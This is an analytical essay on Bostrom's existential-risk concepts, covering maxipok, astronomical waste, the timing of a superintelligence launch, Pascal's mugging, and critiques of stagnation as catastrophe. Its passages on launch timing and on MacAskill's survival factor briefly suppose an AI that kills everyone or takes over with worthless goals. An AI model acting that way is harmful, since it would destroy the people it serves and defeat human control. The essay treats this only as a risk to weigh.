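Extinction and stagnation are failures to reach maturity, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are failures at or after it. In 2002 Bostrom used a looser scheme of "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", after T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. In the later scheme, he counts it as a success, not a catastrophe, if humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe has run down.

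Facts alone can establish extinction or stagnation, but calling a mature civilisation "flawed" requires a value judgement. So two people might agree that humanity had stagnated but disagree about whether that was bad, especially if everyone was content. Bostrom allows for this, since his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered. He notes that one existential catastrophe could even be a blessing if it prevented a worse one.

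### Maxipok

"Maxipok" is short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, where an outcome is OK if it avoids all four kinds of catastrophe. A donor following maxipok would cut the total risk of existential catastrophe from 15 to 14.9 per cent rather than make life much more pleasant for a million people.

Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and says there are clearly other moral ends. He wants such a rule because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* adds that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. Critics can still dispute the stronger claim that almost everyone who wants to do the most good should follow it.

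Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is always that we will soon go extinct. Maximin therefore implies that we should start partying now, which Bostrom calls tempting but implausible.

### The rocket

A rocket could stand on its launch pad for a long time, or drift in space for much longer, but it can't stay in mid-air for long. If its crew reduce the thrust until it just hovers, it will crash when the fuel runs out. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

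Bostrom thinks humanity's present condition is unstable and transitional. He concludes that we should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state, and that a policy that slightly prolongs the present condition could be a mistake.

The comparison depends on the claim that we have left the ground. Bostrom's main reason for thinking so is that the present human condition occupies a narrow band between the minimum technology needed for survival and technological maturity. The longer the period we consider, the less likely humanity is to stay inside that band. That seems right over millions of years, but we can infer little from it about the next two hundred.

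The aim of reaching maturity safely also doesn't tell us how fast to develop technology. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that makes it easy to cause enormous destruction and has no effective defence. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they didn't need fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. A civilisation that draws faster without learning to coordinate may reach a black ball sooner. Engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn fuel, but Bostrom says the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

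### Not knowing the destination

Bostrom's argument applies even if we don't know what final outcome to aim for. Since we may be confused about what is valuable, he thinks we should try to reach a state where people have much better knowledge and judgement, are much better at solving problems that need global cooperation, and have far more technology and resources. Their values would also have remained uncorrupted along the way, or ideally improved.

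Technology and cooperation determine how many futures humanity can choose from. Even if a perfectly reliable genie offered any future people wanted, they would need judgement to foresee what living in each would be like, and sound values to want the good ones. Without judgement, they might pick the future that looks best to everyone and find out too late that it is dismal. Bostrom uses the genie to make this last point, and he counts such a choice as an existential risk.

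On this argument, maturity is an intermediate target, valuable mostly for the choices it leaves open. Bostrom says in a footnote that humanity should ideally keep even the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that it decided to after long deliberation, though only once it was wise enough not to do so by mistake.

More options don't help people who choose badly, so the argument supports reaching maturity only if all four features occur together. The feature concerning values is the hardest to check. Our descendants will probably value different things from us, and Karnofsky's example of a traveller through 300 years of history illustrates how hard it is to tell learning from getting used to something. The argument is also weaker for people who are sure of their aims. A convinced hedonist needs better engineers more than time to reflect, and someone who thinks that no amount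 of bliss can make up for agony may want to permanently rule out some options.

### How many lives are at stake

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought that the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was much greater, because the last 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years. Bostrom estimates how many lives such a future could hold:

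| Future | Inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 1 billion people at a time for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| People on planets of reachable stars | 1 habitable planet per 1,000 stars, each with 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10³⁴ years of life |
| Emulated minds | 10⁴² operations per second from each star, 10¹⁷ per mind, stars that last 5 billion years | 10⁵⁴ years of life |

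The calculation for emulated minds is easiest to follow for a single star. The late futurist Robert Bradbury estimated that very advanced computers could use a star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷, then

10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once

Over five billion years, they would live a combined 5 × 10³⁴ years. One star could therefore support more life in this form than all the biological people in the table's second row. Bostrom's total implies about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars. That number is cautious, since *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper he cites, estimates that our radio signals could eventually pass about a hundred times as many.

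Some of the article's sums contain slips. Bostrom equates 10⁵⁴ years of mental life with 10⁷¹ operations, but this treats 10¹⁷ operations per *second* as if they lasted a mind a whole year. The figure should be about 3 × 10⁷⁸. He also works out the value of lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, assuming only a 1 per cent chance that his largest estimate is right. At a hundred years per life, 10⁵⁴ years make 10⁵² lives, so the value is

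10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

He describes it as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰ lives. The correct figure is 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger. This strengthens his conclusion, but it probably won't persuade anyone who was unmoved by the smaller number.

The choice of inputs affects the estimates more than the slips do. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, arrived at an expected 10³⁰ future lives, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions. If the expected total is 10³⁰, the chance of a future with 10⁵² lives can be at most one in 10²², whereas Bostrom was willing to give it one in a hundred. At the low end, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* mentions that humanity has about 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. With a billion people alive at a time, that comes to two trillion lives,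 which is still about twenty times the number of people who have ever lived.

### The cost of delay

Numbers like these seem to be a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins with the energy that stars are now giving off unused. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. With the same figures for computers and brains, it could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Settling it a century later would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a one-second delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer. Even if there were only biological people, ten billion to a star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

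No charity could compete with bringing that future forward by a second. But Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care far more about safety. Suppose that a mature civilisation would produce a constant amount of value per year until a fixed end date *T* years from now, and that humanity has a probability *p* of getting there after a delay of *d* years. Then

expected value ∝ *p* × (*T* − *d*)

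If *T* is a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the value. Raising *p* by one percentage point gains at least that much. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, and no policy is likely to cause a delay of more than decades. For a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk is therefore "priority number one, two, three and four".

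Strictly speaking, "astronomical waste" is the value lost through delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that people often use the phrase instead for the value lost by never expanding into space or by doing it badly.

Bostrom claims that the reasoning works for many theories of value, including those that value friendship or beauty, as long as a significant part of the value keeps adding up. It could therefore still hold for someone with a moderate preference for variety. Discounting future lives weakens it more than he suggests. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and a life a million years from now counts for practically nothing.

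The reasoning also needs humanity to be safe once it arrives. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Then

expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one more century's worth, whatever the level of risk. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this challenge. The EA Forum's *Summary* of his work explains that if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, a high risk is less worth reducing than a low one, because humanity will probably never reach the most valuable centuries.

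Bostrom would presumably reply that risk won't stay high. He thinks a mature civilisation is unlikely to be ruined, since it could spread over many worlds, would have few dangerous discoveries left to make and could take superintelligent advice. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, humanity could expect to last about a hundred million years. In his argument, then, maturity makes good lives possible and is also supposed to end the period of danger. His reasons for expecting safety are sensible but speculative, and spreading over many planets would give little protection if the colonies threatened one another.

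### People who are alive now

On a person-affecting view, it isn't a loss if delay prevents some people from ever existing. Most future people don't count either, because what we do now will affect who is conceived. In 2003 Bostrom said that the view's implications depend on whether anyone then alive could live to see a mature civilisation. If nobody could, extinction would mean that six billion people each lost perhaps forty years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but of the same order as poverty and disease, so we would have to weigh safety against those problems when deciding what to focus on.

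Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people would live that long below 1 per cent. Those who did could gain billions of years of life. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to avoid extinction and an equally strong reason to hurry, since people who die of old age during a delay would miss those years. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, records the same point.

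Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this into a model. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligent AI would either kill everyone or lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

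(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The more interesting question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that the risk is now 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of itself each year. Waiting a year would remove about two percentage points of risk. But about one person in forty dies each year, and those people lose their 80 per cent chance of a successful launch, which also costs about two points. The two nearly balance, so the best delay is only eight months. In general, it is

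*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *s* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
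| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this table has 31. That looks like a copy of the neighbouring entry, since the paper's own formula gives 31.4.)

The longest delays occur when the danger is great and safety improves slowly but not too slowly. If the risk of killing everyone falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies launching when it has dropped to about 19 per cent, however high it was to begin with.

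Bostrom adds several complications. When the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, and drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good. Bostrom describes the overall pattern as robust, and it is robust in cases like this one. But when the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety doesn't improve, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

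He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system in front of them. In that case, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Testing the system can improve the plan further if people are willing to wait longer when it fails a test. If some other medical advance stopped people from dying of old age, much longer delays could be worthwhile, because far fewer people would die during the wait.

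Bostrom doesn't derive a policy from this. He lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, such as driving the work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries. A short pause might also become a permanent ban, which could mean permanent stagnation if humanity can't reach maturity without advanced AI.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reason for unease is that the basic model counts only average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that its "risk" can also mean the expected share of people who die. If a hundred people had forty years left each, they would have 4,000 years in all. A launch that was certain to kill 97 of them and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200. The model would count that as a gain, though hardly anyone would vote for it. Bostrom also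 discusses diminishing returns to longer life and priority for the worst off, but he argues that prioritising the old, sick and poor would usually favour launching sooner, because they have less time to wait and less to lose.

Bostrom hasn't abandoned his earlier position. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", where a person's different ethical views bargain with one another. If so, the two papers set out two of the views that would bargain. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years to lower the risk by one percentage point, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian may not accept even a one-year delay to lower it by two.

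### When the probabilities are tiny

If we take the figure of 10³⁰ lives at face value, we reach the uncomfortable conclusion that we should let a billion people die to lower existential risk by a hundred-billionth of a billionth. Bostrom writes that one might argue for something like this, then says in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems, which he sets aside.

Bostrom illustrated the problem himself in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger without a weapon tries to talk the philosopher Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe that the man would pay him back, so the man claims magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal gives this even one chance in a quadrillion, he can expect to gain 1,000 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the difficulty in a 2007 post with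 the same title. The size of a promised reward can grow much faster than its credibility falls, because a few symbols can express an unimaginably large number.

Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this would protect him from future muggers. The advice applies well to estimates of future lives, where an error of ten billion can go unnoticed. Allowing for error doesn't remove the problem, because Pascal may still think there is a tiny chance that he calculated correctly.

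Another reply is that value has an upper limit. If a happy, peaceful society of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible outcome, no promised outcome can be good enough to make up for a tiny probability. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out serious difficulties for this view. The welfare of distant aliens could affect what we ought to do today, since they might already have used up most of the available value. A limit on badness is also hard to believe, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, and there are 10²² star systems within reach, then even a chance of around one in 10²² that someone will fill them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation, so tiny probabilities would still dominate the decision.

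*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) replaces expected value with a weaker rule called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This rule alone settles very few choices. But we are extremely uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, partly because nobody knows how big it is. Once we include that uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value come to dominate their alternatives, while gambles that depend on a sufficiently tiny chance of a vast reward do not. On this approach, people could still have good reason to fund work that noticeably reduces existential risk without having to give the mugger anything.

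The case for safety can also be made without relying on tiny probabilities. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he stressed how subjective such estimates are. If a large programme could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, even counting only the eight billion people alive now. One researcher might have only a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, but the programme as a whole would have a large enough chance of preventing extinction to matter, unlike the mugger's offer. Counted this way, safety is an excellent cause, but it no longer outweighs everything else by twenty orders of magnitude, and people would have to compare it with causes such as vaccines and clean water.

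## Whether a contented society that never reaches maturity has failed

Bostrom's advice is for people who want humanity to reach maturity, but some might decide that they already have enough. Imagine ten billion people who live on Earth in freedom and good health. Nearly all of them are happy, and they live to about 100. Every generation discusses whether to develop technology much beyond ours and decides against it. This goes on for 500 million years, until humanity dies out.

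In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a contented society that never reaches maturity suffers an existential catastrophe. He calls this kind of history "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation in which progress levels off far short of maturity. The label applies whether the people are content or a tyrant has forbidden research. Bostrom calls losing the chance of maturity "a prima facie enormous loss", but he also writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. To judge the contented society, we have to ask who loses by its choice.

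### Who loses

If each life lasts a century, the society contains 5 × 10¹⁶ lives in all. Bostrom estimated that a mature civilisation with emulated minds could contain 10⁵² lives. If lives are equally good in both, the contented society achieves about five parts in 10³⁶ of the value it could have achieved. On the total view, that loss is almost as great as the loss from extinction tomorrow.

None of the ten billion people is worse off for this. The only possible loss is that other people never exist, and that is a loss only if creating happy people is a gain and such gains keep adding up however many people there already are.

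In a paper on extinction summarised by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. Suppose that 10⁵² people lived under a galactic tyranny, each with a life a thousandth as good as a life in the contented society. On the total view, the tyranny would be better by a factor of 2 × 10³². Many people would still prefer the contented society on Earth.

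On the average view, only the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives matters. The contented society falls short if mature lives would be better on average, however few of them there were. If a mature civilisation mass-produced mild pleasures instead, the contented society could be better. Robert Adams (1989), discussing Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, agrees with Parfit that the average view is implausible. The view implies that adding someone with a very good life can make the world worse just because other people's lives are even better.

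On a person-affecting view, only people alive when the society makes its choice can lose by it. If mature medicine were thirty years away, they might each lose more than a thousand years of life by forgoing it. Their distant descendants would lose nothing, since they would not have existed under a different policy. Parfit suggested that after three centuries at most, this would be true of everyone alive, and Adams guesses that it would take much less time. If maturity is always more than a lifetime away, each generation can turn it down without depriving anyone.

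The views also differ about how much risk the society should take to reach maturity. Suppose it could build a machine that would bring maturity with probability *p* and otherwise kill everyone. It should build the machine if

*p* × success + (1 − *p*) × failure > staying as it is

| View | Staying as it is | Success | Failure | Smallest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 × 10¹⁶ lives | 10⁵² lives | 0 | About 5 in 10³⁶ |
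| Average | Wellbeing of 8 | Wellbeing of 80 | Wellbeing of 3 | About 6.5% |
| Person-affecting, maturity at once | 50 more years each | 1,400 years each | 0 | About 3.6% |
| Person-affecting, maturity after everyone alive has died | 50 more years each | 50 more years each | 0 | Nothing short of certainty |

The wellbeing levels are invented, and the 1,400 years come from Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. A strict total utilitarian should accept almost certain extinction for a chance too small to distinguish from zero. This is the problem of tiny probabilities again, except that this gamble would almost certainly kill ten billion contented people.

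Animals might also lose. Wild animals would go on starving and falling ill for 500 million years, and Bostrom mentions in a footnote that humans may have a responsibility to help them. Present technology probably can't do much about suffering on that scale.

### A project that could stall

Adams doubts that anyone can rank whole futures with entirely different people in them as better or worse. He would rather start from "a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, science and philosophy, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. He thinks we owe the project some loyalty, and that its continuity and shape matter, as they do in a single person's life.

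Bostrom cites Adams in support because an existential catastrophe would end the project Adams describes or drastically limit its development. Extinction would certainly end it, but the contented society keeps most of it going, since it still has grandchildren, music and arguments about justice. Whether it would continue the scientific part is doubtful, because people could go on wondering what dark matter is but might never find out if they refused to build the instruments.

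For readers who want to rank futures, Adams suggests a principle that would remove much of the total view's case against such a society. Under this principle, once the number of people alive at a time reaches some threshold, *N*, adding more people with the same average and distribution of wellbeing makes the world no better. He found it hard to see why a world of four billion needed more people as "vessels for additional happiness". If *N* is ten billion or less, a mature future would not be better merely because trillions of people lived at once. Its people would also have to live better lives, or perhaps its history would have to be longer.

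The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that humanity has work to complete. He distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of progress towards a worthwhile goal. Art has no end point, but science aims at a systematic understanding of nature and can get closer to it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks extinction would be bad because it would destroy what people are attached to. Knutzen observes that this reason is compatible with a culture that never changes, so it gives little reason to object to the contented society.

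Knutzen imagines that a million years from now all cultural progress stops, because nothing further is feasible. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world. He thinks their individual lives could be full of meaning, but their shared future would lack the kind of meaning that comes from progress. This isn't a claim about welfare. He thinks it would obviously still be meaningful for later people to find a unified theory of the physical forces, even if the discovery made nobody better off. A welfarist will answer that such a discovery is pointless, and Knutzen admits some sympathy with that worry.

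If Knutzen is right, the contented society loses something even if none of its members does. But a mature civilisation has little technology left to invent, and in time it may have little science left to do. It would then stop advancing too, though at a much higher level, and its advantage would be that it had finished the work. Knutzen argues that this gives us some reason to prefer such a future, which is a much weaker claim than that it outweighs a serious risk to ten billion people.

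In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter exactly when humanity dies out. People reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, but he considers this a local and personal concern. The philosopher Michael Cholbi writes that, on Lenman's view, extinction can seem bad only from a "generation-centered perspective". Every generation of the contented society except the last has successors, and a mature civilisation would have a last generation too.

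But Lenman's argument is about how long humanity lasts. Someone could agree that an extra trillion years would add nothing and still regret that nobody in the contented society ever had the kind of life described in "Letter from Utopia".

### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk*, the risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to a definition that groups a nuclear war that kills everyone with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They expect many people to deny that the two outcomes are morally equivalent.

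Bostrom doesn't quite say that stagnation and extinction are equally bad, since one category can contain better and worse outcomes. But he did write that stagnation and the other failures are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. This follows from the total view, and also from the average view if mature lives would be good enough. It is hard to see how it could follow from Lenman's view, or from Adams's if the society kept up its science.

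Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism (here, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable), total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism (the view that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the distant future). They think few people accept all three.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence is suggestive. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male. This shows that organised transhumanists were an unusual group, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanists' premises. They also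 accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry that a small group with growing influence on governments relies on one disputed view when everyone would bear the consequences.

### Whether the pursuit creates the danger

Cremer and Kemp put the risk of extinction from natural hazards at 0 to 0.05 per cent per century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, mostly from human activity. That is more than 300 times Cremer and Kemp's upper figure, although Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes other than extinction. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so rarely consider how to stop developing new technology if it causes most of the danger.

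Some people think no society could choose to stop short of technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp call this view technological determinism. They cite Bostrom's completion conjecture as an example, which is a little unfair because the conjecture is only about what happens if research continues. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research on such weapons. Technologies that people also want for medicine or ordinary business would probably be harder to give up.

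Another reason not to stop is that stopping would be an existential catastrophe by definition. In 2002 Bostrom wrote: "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil." Cremer and Kemp call the result a trap. Humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that it needs constant surveillance to control them, or stop and suffer the catastrophe of never reaching maturity. (Bostrom has discussed surveillance in which everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones.)

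The second half of the trap is weak. The contented society's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is zero only because of how Bostrom defines the term. Someone who sees nothing wrong with its history has no reason to accept surveillance, or any other serious danger, to avoid it.

Ord has a more practical worry, that giving up technological development would ensure that natural risks eventually destroyed us. Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing analysis of this, and suggest that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other technology.

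They seem to be right about the next few thousand years, but their case is weaker over 500 million years. At an extinction risk of 0.05 per cent per century, a species lasts about 200,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, the contented society would have to keep that risk to about one in seven million per century. It might achieve that by adopting technology selectively, but it probably couldn't leave everything as it is now.

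### Potential without technology

Existential catastrophe can be defined without mentioning technology. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's general definition, which refers to potential for desirable development. Bostrom brings in technological maturity only when he divides such catastrophes into classes.

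Whether the contented society has lost its potential depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers three possibilities:

- *The value of the best future that is still possible.* The society keeps this for as long as it could change its mind and still have time to reach maturity.
- *The expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can.* The society keeps this too, on the same condition.
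- *The expected value of the future, given how people are actually likely to act.* This falls enormously if they are almost certain never to change their minds.

Greaves prefers the last, because the others give the wrong result for tyranny. If a global dictatorship had a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, but she thinks the dictatorship's rise should count as an existential catastrophe. Assuming that humanity will act well doesn't help, because it assumes the dictatorship away. Her reasoning is persuasive for people who are trapped, but less obviously right for people who are free to choose otherwise and don't want to.

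Even on Greaves's preferred reading, a free society might lose very little. Suppose that each century there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its members change their minds and safely reach maturity. This would take a million years on average, which is short on Bostrom's timescale, and the chance that it would never happen in all five million centuries would be practically zero. The stagnation would be permanent only if something stopped people from ever changing their minds, and it is hard to think of anything that could do that and leave them free.

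Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's definition is as neutral as it looks. Ord warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology has so corrupted people's choices that they might "completely renounce further technological progress". The contented society could be accused of this. Ord also wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, an idea close to MacAskill's viatopia. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to their potential before they have decided what it is. They concede that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as extinction, but expect much less agreement about which futures are worth protecting.

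### How far the agreement extends

Bostrom argued in 2013 that many moral views besides utilitarianism favour preventing existential catastrophes. A catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, and most people would plausibly support preventing it after informed deliberation. We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Many religious views would condemn the destruction of God's creation. If genocide is wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

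These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they hardly apply to the contented society. It kills nobody and passes on its inheritance for 500 million years. Its members have deliberated about their life and prefer it, so the appeals to preferences and to democracy count in its favour. Bostrom's remaining reason is that the human epic hasn't reached a natural end, which is close to what Adams and Knutzen have in mind.

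More recent work on extinction doesn't obviously change this. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo reports that several theorists now base part of the case for preventing extinction on values other than the welfare of future lives, such as the final value of humanity itself. The contented society would preserve that value for as long as it lasted.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that decisions about which risks to take, and for which future, need democratic legitimacy. They propose surveys and citizens' assemblies, and want researchers to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of what would be lost. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and that voters would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a techno-utopia.

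A vote can give people the right to make a choice, but the choice may still be a bad one, and a democratic world might equally vote to pursue maturity. Either way, the first voters also decide for people not yet born. The contented society partly makes up for this by letting each generation decide again, whereas if a society built the machine and was destroyed by it, nobody would be left to reconsider.

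## Why reaching maturity may not be enough

The *Better Futures* essays, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, argue that a civilisation can survive, grow immensely rich and please nearly everyone in it, and still achieve only a small part of the value within its reach. This is the main challenge to the view, which someone who follows maxipok might hold, that the hard part is over once humanity is technologically mature and safe from extinction.

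### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell treat the expected value of the long-run future as roughly the product of two numbers:

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S* (for "surviving") is the probability that nothing this century locks humanity into a future worth almost nothing. Extinction or a takeover by an AI with worthless goals would do that. *F* (for "flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a disaster. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

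In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving (*S*), and the future if it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one (*F*), so the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one in expectation. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Keeping the 20 per cent risk but guaranteeing the best feasible future if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

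In general, the ratio between the two gains is

[*S* ÷ (1 − *S*)] ÷ [*F* ÷ (1 − *F*)]

The ratio of the gain from perfecting the future to the gain from removing the risk is very sensitive to *S*, the chance of survival, and *F*, the value of the future if we survive as a share of the best possible. It is only 1.9 when *S* is 65 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent, but 9,801 when *S* is 99 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent. Perfecting the future gains more whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Someone who thinks humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and expects a future 10 per cent as good as the best possible, should therefore value the two equally. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) acknowledges that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely.

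The chance of survival and *F*, the value of the future if we survive, may also be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9 per cent on average. MacAskill and Trammell compare this with a plain average of 10 per cent and conclude that saving the world is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. But since *F* assumes survival, the average should be weighted by each world's chance of surviving. That raises it to 12 per cent, so saving the world is worth less than a sixth of what it seemed.

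*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, gives a case where maxipok recommends the worse option. Terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, even though the expected value is 0.95 of that of a safe and free civilisation with the government and 0.99 without it.

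Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track", much as an object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled in. If so, middling futures might be rare. MacAskill and Assadi respond with the example of an immortal dictator whose regime never falls. He might discover what is valuable and not care, or refuse to find out because he likes the aims he has. His civilisation could then stay anywhere between dreadful and excellent.

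Part of this disagreement is about what counts as survival. A future stuck for ever at 10 per cent of the best feasible one has lost most of its possible value, so Bostrom could call it a flawed realisation, whereas MacAskill counts it as survival. As Bostrom words it, maxipok already covers much of what MacAskill calls flourishing, but it attaches no value to improving a future from 60 to 90 per cent of the best feasible one.

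### Common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer.

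They measure value by gambles. Common-sense utopia is worth a tenth of the best feasible future if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their argument, they admit that intuition strongly favours taking the certain utopia. They think this intuition is mistaken.

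If more good lives make the world better, a mature civilisation that stays near one star misses nearly all the value it could have created, and nobody in it will notice because the people who would have lived elsewhere were never created. It might also treat digital minds wrongly. If people may own them like any other software, those minds could have far worse lives than they otherwise would, but letting them outvote humans would be a disaster on any view that sees something special in human values. The civilisation might fill itself with happiness machines when other things matter too, or fail to build them when only happiness matters. Settling other stars would be a catastrophe for people who want most of the universe kept as a nature reserve, but so would leaving them barren for people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock.

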